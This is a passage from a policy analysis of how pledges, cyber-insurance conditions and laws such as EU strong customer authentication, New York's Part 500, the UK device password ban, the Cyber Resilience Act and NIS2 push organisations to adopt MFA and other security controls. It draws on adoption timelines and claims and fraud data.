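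CISA let each company decide how to meet the goals and show its progress. A company could start with a few products and publish a plan for the rest. The promises weren't legally binding, and ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* pointed out that CISA could do little if signatories picked only the goals they liked.

*These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*, from The Record, reports that after six months, signatories said they had made significant improvements. Jack Cable, a CISA official, told The Record that the pledge was helping companies make incremental changes faster than before. CISA had decided not to remove companies that fell behind. The progress reports it collects come from the companies themselves.

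The list of companies that had signed CISA's pledge had grown to 367 by mid-2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*. But Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) argues that voluntary pledges have underdelivered. It cites CISA's finding that 41.5% of entries in the KEV catalog involve types of flaw that have ranked among the most dangerous almost every year since 2019. This is weak evidence against the pledge, since many of those flaws are in software that companies wrote long before they signed. A difference-in-differences study comparing MFA use among signatories' customers and customers of similar companies that did not sign would be more useful.

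The pledge remains voluntary, and CISA has archived its launch announcement. But a senior official still cited the wider Secure by Design initiative in July 2026 (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). In its new strategy, published that October, CISA promises guidance and best practices on software security (MeriTalk, *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*).

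A government would probably get more from a narrower request to fewer companies. It could ask the largest providers of business email and login services to require phishing-resistant MFA for every administrator by a set date, and to publish figures on enrolment, lockouts and compromised accounts from before and after the change. The companies could refuse, so the government would need to offer an incentive, such as preference when it buys software. It should also make the request public so that customers can object before a default changes.

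The US government could begin with its own suppliers. In May 2026 Microsoft still didn't enforce its Azure MFA rule in the separate cloud it runs for US government customers. The agencies that use this cloud are already under orders to use MFA, and Microsoft could enforce those orders by blocking administrators who don't use it.

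## Making cyber insurance conditional on security controls

An insurer can refuse to cover customers that don't use MFA, although it can't turn MFA on in their systems as a platform operator can. Cyber insurance pays some of the costs of an attack, such as investigation, legal help, lost income and sometimes a ransom. For years insurers competed partly by asking few questions about security. That changed around 2020 and 2021, after heavy losses from ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

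### From application to claim

In *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place*, Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023) describe how insurers in the UK market check their customers. They interviewed 65 professionals between September 2021 and February 2022, then held a workshop with another 31. Thirty of the interviewees worked in insurance and only seven worked for organisations that buy it, so the study is better evidence of what insurers demanded than of how customers responded.

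A policy usually goes through these stages:

1. **Application.** The customer fills in a form about its security, usually with a broker's help. One large broker wouldn't even discuss a policy with customers that lacked any of five controls: MFA for privileged accounts, EDR, encrypted and tested backups, strict management of privileged access, and email filtering.
2. **Outside scan.** Many insurers scan the customer's internet-facing systems for obvious weaknesses.
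3. **Quotation or refusal.** The insurer sets a price, a limit and exclusions, or turns the customer down. Large organisations often need several insurers to share the risk, and each may insist on its own review.
4. **Alerts.** Some insurers keep scanning during the policy and warn customers about new flaws.
5. **Renewal.** Most policies last a year, after which the insurer can change its conditions.
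6. **Claim.** After an attack, the insurer pays for specialists and other covered losses. It may also check whether the application was accurate.

Both forms and scans miss a lot. One security consultant told Mott and colleagues that an insurer's scan had flagged a network his firm had deliberately left open for training, and had "completely missed everything else". An incident responder said a reasonable security assessment costs at least £15,000, not much less than most organisations pay for the policy itself. Insurers can't afford to inspect most customers properly, so they mainly rely on the form.

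Some insurers have looked for ways to influence customers between renewals. An underwriter described a clause that gives a customer a set time to fix a newly discovered flaw, after which the insurer limits cover for attacks that exploit it. One large US insurer's gentler version makes the customer bear a growing share of the loss if it hasn't installed a patch after 46, 90, 180 and 365 days. Even 46 days is far longer than the three days US agencies now have to fix the most dangerous flaws.

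### Why insurers used to ask so little

Early cyber insurers checked customers more closely than later ones did. Woods and Wolff report in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* that around 2000, AIG offered a 25% discount to customers with a security certificate, and one insurer estimated that the best insurers spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on helping clients prevent losses. High profits attracted more insurers. As insurers competed for customers, they replaced most audits with questionnaires.

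In *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* by Woods and Moore, nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market explain how this competition worked. Brokers steered customers towards the insurers with the easiest applications, so an insurer that asked harder questions lost business. Brokers also tend to earn a percentage of the premium, which gives them a reason to negotiate for broader cover with fewer security duties rather than a lower price with more duties. In one study of US regulatory filings, 45% of insurers' pricing formulas didn't use any information about the customer's security.

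Insurance discounts for good security usually save customers too little to pay for a control, although many people had expected insurers to reward security this way. The control in the earlier example costs £10,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a £300,000 breach by two percentage points. If a policy paid £200,000 of that loss, the control would save the insurer £4,000 a year on average and the customer £2,000. Even if the insurer passed on its whole saving as a discount, the customer would gain £6,000 a year, which is less than the control costs.

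Customers have much more to lose if an insurer refuses cover. They would lose the whole policy, including access to lawyers and investigators, and might breach a contract that requires them to have insurance. But the threat works only if other insurers won't cover them without the control either.

### How ransomware changed the terms

Before ransomware, the main cyber claims came from breaches of personal data, mostly at large firms. Ransomware could stop almost any business from operating, and from 2018 it was the biggest source of losses. The table shows the loss ratios (the cost of claims as a percentage of premiums) of the five largest US cyber insurers of 2018, using regulators' figures from Woods and Wolff.

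| Insurer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chubb | 29% | 28% | 61% | 77% | 54% |
| AXA | 57% | 66% | 98% | 87% | 66% |
| AIG | 36% | 55% | 101% | 131% | 48% |
| Travelers | 23% | 32% | 86% | 73% | 35% |
| Beazley | 8% | 22% | 48% | 39% | 20% |

Insurers also pay staff and brokers, so they can lose money at a loss ratio well below 100%. By May 2021, several North American insurers were refusing applicants without MFA, according to Tech Newsday's *Cyber Insurers Now Demanding Corporations Have MFA* (2021). The article also claims that insurers were losing $5 for every $1 of premium by 2020, far more than any of these companies lost.

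In Britain, workshop participants told Mott and colleagues that premiums had roughly doubled in a year. Insurers most often demanded multi-factor authentication, separate network segments, offline backups, regular patching, endpoint detection and response, and limits on remote access. Insurers could demand these controls because many of their competitors had suffered similar losses at the same time and customers had fewer alternatives.

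Loss ratios fell in 2022, but it is unclear how much the new controls contributed. A loss ratio falls when premiums rise, even if claims stay the same. The five insurers in the table wrote about 23% more cyber premium in 2022 than in 2021, which alone would have cut their combined ratio from 82% to 67%. It fell to 50%, so their claims costs must also have fallen, by roughly a quarter. The estimate is rough because insurers calculate loss ratios on a slightly different measure of premium. Better security may have helped, but insurers had also reduced cover and turned away risky customers. Woods and Wolff add that the war in Ukraine may have disrupted ransomware gangs.

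Insurers raised their standards to protect their profits. Tom Baker and Anja Shortland, who study how insurers influence their customers, argue that insurers govern to support business rather than to improve security for its own sake. An insurer may therefore prefer quick recovery to prevention if recovery costs less. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues more harshly that the industry encourages firms to choose the cheapest response, which is often to pay the ransom (Schneier (2021), in *Insurance and Ransomware*). Paying can make sense for one victim and its insurer, but it gives criminals more money for the next attack.

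### How fast a renewal condition can spread

Yearly renewal limits how quickly a new condition can reach policyholders. If all insurers introduced a condition on the same day and renewals were spread evenly over the year, half of policyholders would have to meet it within six months and all of them within twelve. This is fast compared with the three years the payment card council gave merchants for its wider MFA rule.

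Adoption is slower in practice because insurers don't all start together, and some renew a policy on the promise that the customer will improve by the following year. Hamilton still hadn't finished rolling out MFA more than a year after its insurer asked for it. Multi-year policies also delay adoption. If a quarter of customers had two-year policies and the rest had one-year policies, only 87.5% would come up for renewal in the first year.

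The condition also reaches only the 47% of UK businesses that report having cyber cover. Suppose every insurer asked for MFA, 90% of customers answered truthfully that they had it, and 70% of those had it on every important system. Effective coverage after a year would be:

0.47 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 30%

After six months it would be 15%. The true figure would probably be lower, because most of those businesses have cyber cover only as part of a wider policy, and insurers ask fewer questions when they sell standard packages to small firms. Some of the 30% would also have had MFA without the condition.

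Insurers took longer to start requiring security controls than customers took to reach their next renewal. About three years passed between ransomware becoming the largest source of losses and reports in May 2021 that insurers were refusing coverage. President Biden ordered US agencies to adopt MFA that same month. Insurers didn't need to consult anyone or pass a law, but they had little reason to risk losing customers until claims became expensive.

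### Whether insurers caused firms to adopt MFA

There is little evidence that insurers' requirements caused more organisations to adopt MFA. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* reports that by 2025, between 90% and 100% of organisations in data from the insurance broker Marsh used MFA. But there is no comparable figure from before insurers required it, so the data can't show how much adoption rose. Marsh's clients are also probably larger than the average business, and large firms are more likely to use MFA anyway.

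Meyer and colleagues found that MFA was already spreading quickly, and Microsoft and the US government were promoting it at the same time as insurers. The organisations in Marsh's data also reported their own controls. Secret Double Octopus' *No MFA, No Policy* correctly says that a "yes" on an insurance application doesn't verify that MFA has been deployed, although the company sells login software and so benefits if insurers demand more proof.

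Interviews by Mott and colleagues support the idea that insurers had an effect. Underwriters said they forced customers to meet higher minimum standards, and the researchers concluded that insurers are more likely than security vendors to change what customers do. But the interviewees mostly described what insurers demanded, and the study didn't measure how many customers had each control before and after those demands.

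Insurers could use renewal dates to test whether these conditions increase adoption. If an insurer introduces an MFA condition on 1 January, customers that renew in January have to meet it about 11 months before those that renew in December. The two groups should otherwise be similar, as long as the insurer doesn't choose the dates. A difference-in-differences study could compare their MFA use over the year, preferably using login providers' records rather than customers' own answers. If both groups adopted MFA at the same rate, the condition probably had little effect.

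### Which controls go with fewer claims

Insurers and brokers hold customers' answers about their security and records of their incidents and claims. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched answers to a self-assessment questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, analysts divided the chance of a claim or reported incident among organisations without it by the chance among those with it, so a result of two means that organisations without the control were twice as likely to have a claim or reported incident.

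| Control | Ratio | Organisations that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that automatically enforce secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Control over administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security, a forerunner of current EDR | 2.23 | 82% |
| Target of seven days to patch high-severity flaws | 2.19 | 24% |
| Target of seven days to patch critical flaws | 1.57 | 53% |
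| MFA for remote access, administrators and critical systems together | 1.44 | – |

The MFA result depended on how widely organisations used it. Those that met all three MFA conditions were about 31% less likely to have an incident than those without these controls. Taken separately, MFA for administrators had a ratio of 0.85 and MFA for critical systems 0.84, meaning organisations with them reported slightly more incidents. This may be because organisations that face more attacks are more likely to use MFA in these two areas, and it's unlikely that MFA made them less safe.

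The same problem could inflate other ratios. A seven-day target for patching high-severity flaws was associated with a larger reduction in incidents than a target for critical flaws, which are more dangerous. A firm that tries to patch even high-severity flaws within a week is probably well run in many other ways. The analysts considered each control separately, so they didn't remove the effect of the others.

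The largest ratio may also be less certain than it looks, because only 4% of organisations lacked the control. The report doesn't give the number of organisations, but if there were 1,000 and 2% of those with the control reported an incident, a ratio of 5.58 would be based on four or five incidents among the 40 without it. Marsh McLennan sells insurance broking and security advice, and it says the findings can help clients look better to insurers.

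Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) describes a larger 2025 follow-up that compared thousands of organisations' self-assessments with claims data. Broad use again seemed to matter. Marsh reported that each 25% increase in the share of workstations and laptops with EDR was associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach, and that phishing-resistant MFA was associated with a 9% lower chance than other MFA. Incident planning also ranked near the top, but a plan mostly helps after attackers get in, so having one may simply be another sign of a well-run organisation. The same caveat applies to the claims figures for Cyber Essentials.

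Some direct evidence supports the use of alerts. One insurer that specialises in technology scanned its customers for weaknesses that ransomware gangs exploit and told them what it found. It reported a 65% drop in ransomware claims from April to September 2020. The figure is self-reported and has no comparison group, but other insurers' ransomware claims were rising sharply at the time, so a general fall in attacks is unlikely to explain the drop. Alerts also reach customers immediately, whereas a new condition has to wait for renewal.

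### True answers about unfinished controls

A customer can answer all of an insurer's questions truthfully and still be badly protected. One company correctly told its insurer that it had EDR everywhere, but it had never switched the software from learning about normal activity to blocking attacks. Another company, whose insurer required backups, had a backup process but hadn't made a backup for 18 months.

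Forms that ask about MFA leave similar gaps. At a 2022 conference covered in Insurance Journal's *What Cyber Underwriters Miss*, a manager from the security company Trend Micro said that firms often exempt executives who find MFA inconvenient. An investigator at Palo Alto Networks, another security company, often found MFA turned on but only partly configured. An underwriter replied that insurers selling many policies sometimes can't ask much more than whether the control is in place.

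Some answers on insurance applications are also false. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued a customer, International Control Services, alleging that the company used MFA only to protect its firewall after claiming wider use on its application. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, so the company had no cover for the ransomware attack it had suffered. As at Hamilton, the missing control came to light only after the attack.

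Woods and Moore report that Columbia Casualty's refusal to cover a breach at Cottage Health System because of default settings and missing patches was the first case of its kind. Many in the industry thought Cottage should have negotiated to remove the terms that allowed the refusal. An insurer that often refuses claims gets a reputation for not paying, which puts off customers and brokers. But if customers expect insurers to pay anyway, a security condition gives them little reason to finish putting the required controls in place.

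Earlier checks would benefit both insurers and customers. Partnerships with Google and Microsoft could let insurers see whether a customer has turned on MFA, instead of asking. Google's programme was at first open only to US customers with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion, so it excluded the small firms that insurers find hardest to assess. The data from each partnership also covers only that provider's systems. Woods and Wolff found that many insurers with these partnerships still send questionnaires.

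Some security vendors offer warranties that pay the customer if the product fails to stop an attack. These often set stricter requirements than insurance policies do, and the vendor can see whether the customer meets them. But the cover customers get in return is narrow. The backup company Rubrik advertised a $5 million ransomware warranty, but only customers that stored five petabytes of data with it could get the full amount, so most had much less protection than the advertised figure suggests.

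### Organisations that insurers don't reach

Small firms often have weak security and little contact with insurers. Insurance Journal reported that 54% of small and medium-sized firms in a 2022 Cyber Readiness Institute survey didn't use MFA. When small firms buy cyber cover, the insurer may accept them with few questions, because a claim from a business with little data and turnover won't cost much. An interviewee told Mott and colleagues that if such a firm had paid £1,500 for a policy, it would be cheaper for the insurer to send it a new laptop.

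Some larger organisations couldn't get cover at any reasonable price. Interviewees named local government, schools, hospitals, airlines and manufacturers as sectors that insurers were avoiding. One said his company would not insure public bodies "even with good security". Insurance gives a council no incentive to install MFA if it would be refused cover anyway, even though security in such bodies tends to be poor and an attack can disrupt public services.

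Higher standards don't bring more organisations into the market either. The share of UK businesses with some form of cyber cover rose only from 43% in 2022 to 47% in the latest survey. Prices have fallen since 2022, which may have made insurance easier to buy, but few of the firms that had gone without it have bought it.

### Falling prices and AI-driven attacks in 2026

Insurers have lost much of the bargaining power they had in 2021. Cyber insurance rates fell by 5% worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, the twelfth quarterly fall in a row, according to Marsh data in the Polish business article *Ceny ubezpieczeń na świecie spadły o 6% w drugim kwartale 2026 roku*. In the US they fell by 2%. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026) reported that commercial insurance rates in general were still falling in the third quarter, with some signs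 of stabilising.

Insurers compete on terms as well as price. Rzeczpospolita's *Ceny polis na świecie nadal spadają* reported that customers who renewed that quarter could get higher limits, lower deductibles and more long-term contracts. In Poland, some customers that had struggled to find a second offer the previous year now had several. Insurers once stopped asking hard questions under these conditions.

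Cheaper insurance probably won't make firms remove MFA they have already installed. It is more likely to discourage insurers from requiring new controls. An insurer that now wants phishing-resistant MFA or three-day patching has to ask customers for new spending while its competitors offer them a better deal. Marsh's finding of a 9% lower chance of a breach with phishing-resistant MFA gives insurers a reason to ask for it, but that reduction may not be worth losing a customer.

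Attackers' use of AI could make cyber insurance prices rise again if it causes enough expensive claims. *Cyber insurance growth challenged as rates fall and AI evolves* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the reinsurer Swiss Re expects demand to keep growing but thinks better understanding is needed for that growth to last. A Marsh manager in Poland told Rzeczpospolita that AI was playing a larger role in both attack and defence. So far, prices have kept falling despite these concerns. *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reports that US prices may be close to their lowest point, because loss ratios are rising and customers find it harder to negotiate further cuts.

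If insurers respond to AI as they did to ransomware, they will tighten their conditions after heavy losses, and customers will take another year to meet those conditions as their policies renew. An insurer could act sooner by scanning customers more often and writing patch deadlines into policies. But an insurer that does this alone could lose customers to less demanding competitors, as could one that asked for MFA in 2018.

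### Public standards, shared data and compulsory cover

A 2021 research paper quoted by Schneier proposed that government and industry develop minimum security standards for insurers to use, that they collect and share more data, and that they require government suppliers to buy cyber insurance. The minimum standards seem the most useful of these proposals.

Woods and Moore think a joint standard like the card networks' would probably break competition law, so insurers can't easily agree on one themselves. A regulator could set one for all of them, for example MFA on remote access and administrator accounts, plus a tested offline backup. Brokers then couldn't find an insurer that didn't ask about these controls, even when prices were falling. The standard would need more than one level. Participants in the study by Mott and colleagues thought Cyber Essentials was too basic for larger firms,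 but a small firm that can't meet a demanding standard would lose its cover. Instead of refusing such firms, insurers could give them help and a few months to comply.

Shared claims data would show which controls the standard should include. But insurers record claims in different formats and see their data as a commercial advantage, and lawyers who lead incident investigations often limit what anyone writes down about the cause. A regulator could start by collecting a few facts for each policy: the customer's size and sector, the controls it declared, whether anyone verified them, and the cost of any claim. Even this would produce much larger samples than one broker has, and independent researchers could check the results.

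Compulsory cover would deal with low take-up, but it could make other problems worse. Firms that buy insurance only because they have to will tend to choose the cheapest policy with the fewest questions. Insurers could still refuse whole sectors, so compulsion might stop some suppliers from trading unless the government also guaranteed them cover. Several people whom Mott and colleagues consulted doubted that a government guarantee would help, and one warned that it would encourage insurers and victims to spend freely. The government can ask its own suppliers for the controls directly, as it does with Cyber Essentials. Insurance would also provide money to pay for damage, so it may be worth requiring from suppliers whose failure would cost the public a lot.

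## Legislating security duties for companies and products

A statute can bind organisations that have no insurance, government contracts or demanding customers, but it can take years to have an effect. The European Commission proposed stronger authentication for electronic payments in 2013, and most online card payments in the EU didn't comply until 2021.

### What a legislator has to choose

A law can name a control, such as MFA, or require "appropriate" security and leave each organisation to work out what that means. A named control is easier to check, but criminals may find a way around it before anyone updates the law. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for critical sectors, requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures. This lets a small water company do less than a national electricity grid operator, but both have to guess what a regulator will accept. Legislators can also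 put a general duty in the law and let a regulator write the details, as the EU did for payments.

The law can bind the organisations that operate systems or the manufacturers that supply them. A manufacturer can fix a weakness in millions of devices before selling them, but rules for new products don't improve the ones people already own. If a type of device lasts ten years and owners replace a tenth of them each year, only 30% of those in use will comply three years after the law takes effect, even if every new one does.

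Under NIS2, regulators can inspect "essential" organisations, such as large energy companies, at any time, but generally act against less critical ones only after signs of a failure. This saves inspectors' time, but problems at the less critical organisations may go unnoticed until an attack.

Legislators also decide how much notice to give. A long notice period helps organisations that have a lot to change, but lets the others wait.

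### Strong customer authentication in Europe

The EU's revised Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. Customers must give two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). For remote payments, the authentication code must also be tied to the amount and the recipient, so a criminal can't reuse it for a different payment.

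The European Banking Authority (EBA) wrote the detailed standards. They came into force on 14 March 2018 and applied from 14 September 2019, according to A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Opinion on Strong Customer Authentication Deadline* (2019). Firms therefore had 18 months' notice of the final rules. But an online card payment involves a merchant, its payment processor, the bank that issued the card and a customer who has to enrol, and all of them had to be ready.

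On 21 June 2019, 12 weeks before the deadline, the EBA allowed national regulators to give "limited additional time" to firms that agreed a plan for the change. Nearly every regulator in the EU announced that it would do so for online card payments, according to Bird & Bird's *Strong Customer Authentication (SCA)*. The EBA didn't set an end date until 16 October, a month after the rules had taken legal effect, when it chose 31 December 2020 (EBA (2019)).

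The EBA also told payment firms to report their progress, so this is one of the few security laws with good data on what happened around the deadline. The figures below come from the EBA's *Report on the data provided by payment service providers on their readiness* (2021). A payment counted as non-compliant if it was made without SCA and was neither exempt nor outside the rules.

| Online card payments | June 2020 | September 2020 | December 2020 | April 2021 |
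|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants able to support SCA (median country) | 70% | 74% | 91% | 96% |
| Payments where the card issuer requested SCA (median country) | 10% | 13% | 16% | 28% |
| Non-compliant payments (median country) | 73% | 63% | 60% | 11% |
| Fraud as a share of spending, reported by card issuers (average) | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.06% |

In December 2020, 91% of merchants in the median country could support strong customer authentication (SCA), but 60% of payments still didn't comply. By April 2021, that share had fallen to 11%. Most merchants had evidently done the technical work but hadn't started using it. They had a reason to wait, because a shop that added a checkout step before its rivals did could lose sales. A common deadline removes that disadvantage, but only if firms expect regulators to enforce it.

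Much of the improvement in compliance came from exemptions. Between December and April, the share of payments for which card issuers requested strong customer authentication rose by 12 percentage points in the median country, while the share they exempted rose from 6% to 31%. Exemptions are more than paper compliance, because a payment firm that uses one becomes liable if the payment turns out to be unauthorised.

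Fraud halved over the ten months. The EBA suggests that SCA may have been the cause, but something else was probably reducing fraud too, because half of the fall came before the end of December, when non-compliance had dropped by only 13 points. The other half came while non-compliance dropped by a further 49 points. If SCA caused all of the later fall, each month of delay cost about €300 for every €1 million that customers spent online.

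The UK delayed for longer. Computer Weekly reported that its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), first moved the 2019 deadline to March 2021, citing the rules' complexity and firms' lack of preparation, then added six months because of the pandemic. The FCA's *Deadline extension for Strong Customer Authentication* added another six months, moving the deadline to 14 March 2022. Firms that were ready in 2019 waited two and a half years before their competitors had to meet the same standard.

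Regulators could instead have phased in the rule by payment size, requiring SCA first for large payments and then for progressively smaller ones. Some national authorities considered this in early 2021, according to the Banco de España, Spain's central bank. This approach would protect the largest sums first while disrupting relatively few purchases.

### Why exempt payments are a poor comparison

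The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the EBA and the European Central Bank, compares payments with and without SCA across the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. In 2024 the fraud rate for card payments within the EEA was twice as high without SCA as with it. For credit transfers, which customers send directly from their bank accounts, the rate was higher with SCA.

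SCA almost certainly doesn't make transfers more dangerous. The exemptions cover payments that criminals rarely target, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts and payments through secure corporate systems. In this invented example, a bank divides its transfers by risk and uses SCA only for the dangerous ones:

| | Low-risk transfers | High-risk transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud rate without SCA | 0.01% | 0.20% |
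| Does the bank use SCA? | No | Yes, and it stops three-quarters of the fraud |
| Fraud rate that the bank reports | 0.01% | 0.05% |

The transfers with SCA have five times as much fraud as the others, although SCA works very well.

The overall comparison for card payments also depends partly on how many people tap a card in a shop. Most in-person payments without SCA are contactless, and they have very little fraud. In 2024, criminals stole 0.091% of the money spent in remote card payments but 0.007% of the money spent in person.

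Payment firms with low fraud rates can skip strong customer authentication (SCA) for remote payments of up to €500 that they judge to be low-risk. In 2024 the fraud rate for card payments under this exemption was between 0.08% and 0.09%, close to the average for all remote card payments. Firms may be poor at identifying safe payments, or SCA may have brought the fraud rate for riskier payments down to about the same level. A payment firm could investigate by requiring SCA for a random sample of the payments it would normally exempt.

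In the report, card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where SCA may not be mandatory, than for domestic payments. The EBA (2025) cited this figure when it announced that the report confirmed the benefits of SCA. But cross-border payments are riskier in general. About 70% of card fraud by value was cross-border, and 30% involved a recipient outside the EEA. Combined with the report's other ratios, these shares imply that payments between EEA countries had about five times the domestic fraud rate, although the same SCA rules cover both. Payments between EEA countries are therefore a fairer baseline, and payments to recipients outside the EEA had roughly three and a half times their fraud rate. Even this gap may partly reflect differences between merchants inside and outside the EEA.

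SCA is also little help when a criminal persuades customers to send the money themselves. Such deception accounted for 74% of credit transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud, compared with 38% for card fraud. The EBA and ECB suggest this may be partly because some payment firms treat every payment with SCA as authorised, even if a criminal tricked the customer into approving it. Legislators who require a control should therefore decide who bears the loss when the control works as designed but the customer still loses money.

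### New York's widening MFA rule

New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms in the state. Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, took effect in 2017. It originally required multi-factor authentication (MFA) mainly for people connecting to a firm's internal network from outside, so an intruder already inside might not face a second check.

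In November 2023 the New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) amended Part 500, its cybersecurity regulation, and gave firms two years to meet the last of the new requirements. Orrick's *NYDFS' amendments go into effect on November 1* (2025) explains that, from 1 November 2025, covered firms must require multi-factor authentication for "any individual accessing any information systems", unless an exemption applies. A firm's chief information security officer can approve other safeguards instead, but the firm has to document them.

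The regulator has called MFA one of the "most effective and inexpensive" ways to reduce risk, according to Hogan Lovells. Yet Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Final Cybersecurity Rules* (2025) notes that the regulator allowed two years to comply because of the cost and burden. Both can be true because the new rule also covers old systems that don't support MFA and are expensive to replace.

Despite the long notice period, some guidance came late. Mondaq reports that NYDFS published detailed answers to questions about the wider MFA rule on 10 December 2025, almost six weeks after firms had to comply, and amended two of them in early 2026. A firm that had built its system on a reasonable reading of the rule could then have more work to do.

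Every year, firms must either certify to the regulator that they complied or admit that they did not. The certification for 2025 was due on 15 April 2026 (InsureReinsure (2026)), but the wider MFA rule had been in force for only the last two months of 2025. The first certification to cover a full year under the rule is due in April 2027. Firms attest to their own compliance, so the certifications don't prove that MFA works on every system.

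The regulator enforces this through investigations and fines. Hogan Lovells describes MFA as one of the regulator's top enforcement priorities, and Corbado, which sells login technology, points to several recent penalties of more than $1 million. NYDFS announced a cybersecurity settlement with the insurer Delta Dental on 30 April 2026, according to Bright Defense's *New NYDFS Rules Tighten Compliance For Financial Firms*. That was 15 days after the certifications were due, so the case probably concerned earlier conduct and doesn't show how the regulator will enforce the wider rule.

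### A narrow product law and a broad one

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 took effect for consumer devices on 29 April 2024. It bans universal default passwords, which let anyone who knows the factory password for one device log in to others of the same model. Manufacturers must also provide a way to report flaws and state how long they will supply security updates, but the law doesn't set a minimum period.

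The ban on shared default passwords is cheap to enforce, because an inspector can buy two devices of the same model and compare their passwords. It also protects customers who never change a setting, but it doesn't address flaws in the software itself.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader, applying to most hardware and software that can connect to another device or network. It makes manufacturers responsible for handling flaws throughout a product's life. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027, a date that McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* still gave in September 2026.

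Before the Act, manufacturers mostly disclosed flaws voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). The new reporting duty applies to products already on the market, so it can have an effect long before owners replace them. The design rules generally apply only to products placed on the market from December 2027.

Reports can help authorities warn other users, but they also contain information that attackers want. National incident response teams normally pass the reports on to their counterparts in other countries. In exceptional cases, they can delay this for security reasons, according to the European Commission.

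The EU's reporting website opened on the day the reporting duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had published instructions in advance, but three weeks before the deadline manufacturers still didn't have the site's final address (SIQ's *Reminder* (2026)). They could prepare their staff and procedures, but couldn't practise on the live system beforehand.

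There is no good evidence yet on how many manufacturers are changing their designs ahead of 2027. Those that plan products years in advance have a reason to do so, since a model launched in 2026 may still be in production after the deadline. Law firms and certifiers published many checklists before September 2026, which shows demand for advice but not that companies were ready.

### Waiting for 27 national laws

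The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. NIS2 is a directive, so each state has to transpose it, or write it into national law, before it binds organisations there. The EU adopted NIS2 in December 2022 and gave states until 17 October 2024 to transpose it.

Most EU states were late in transposing the NIS 2 directive into national law. In November 2024 the European Commission sent formal notices to 23 of the 27 states, and The Record reported that only six had transposed the directive by January 2025. That month, states were also supposed to give ENISA a list of certain digital providers covered by the directive, as *NIS 2 across the EU* (2026) explains, although most had no law under which those providers could register.

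How many states have transposed NIS2 depends on what counts as transposition. In May 2025 the Commission sent 19 states a further warning, but ICTTF's *Has Your Country Transposed the NIS2 Directive?* (2025) notes that some had already passed laws and hadn't notified the Commission of all the necessary measures. By March 2026 five states still had no law: France, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain. Spain hadn't yet sent a draft to its parliament (Cullen International's *How are EU member states transposing NIS2* (2026)).

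In July 2026 the Commission took all of these except Luxembourg to the EU's Court of Justice and asked for a lump-sum fine and daily penalties, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026). The deadline had passed almost 21 months earlier. These four of the 27 member states have about three-tenths of the EU's population. Their governments would pay the penalties, while companies in those countries could keep waiting for a national law that sets out their duties.

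States that pass a law still have to appoint supervisors, identify the organisations it covers and begin checking them. The number of national laws therefore measures how far the duty has spread, not how many organisations have improved their security. The Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 on 20 January 2026 (CDE Almería), so the rules may change before every state has applied them.

### From proposal to practice

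| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Duty began | Time from proposal to duty | When practice could be measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU payment authentication | July 2013 | November 2015 | September 2019 | 6 years 2 months | Payment data from June 2020, with 11% of payments non-compliant by April 2021 |
| New York's wider MFA rule | November 2022 | November 2023 | November 2025 | 3 years | First certifications in April 2026 |
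| UK default password ban | November 2021 | December 2022 | April 2024 | 2 years 5 months | Product checks from April 2024 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | September 2022 | October 2024 | September 2026 | 4 years | Reports from September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | September 2022 | October 2024 | December 2027 | 5 years 3 months | Product checks from December 2027 |
| NIS2 | December 2020 | December 2022 | October 2024, where states had transposed it | 3 years 10 months | Country by country, after each national law |

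The UK's narrow law was the fastest, probably because it required manufacturers to change very little. A broad law can gain some of the same speed by starting its simplest duty early. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does this with the duty to report flaws, which manufacturers can begin doing without redesigning a product.

New York's regulator took a year to finalize its proposed rule, half as long as the EU took to adopt NIS2. It didn't need a new statute because it already had the power to set rules for the firms it licenses. Legislators could give other regulators similar power to update a list of required controls. But New York firms had two years after the rule was final to adopt MFA everywhere, so finalizing it in six months would have shortened the three-year wait by only a sixth. The regulator could have saved more time by setting an earlier deadline for systems that already supported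 MFA and keeping the two-year deadline for systems that firms had to replace.

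## Using liability to reward security and punish false assurances

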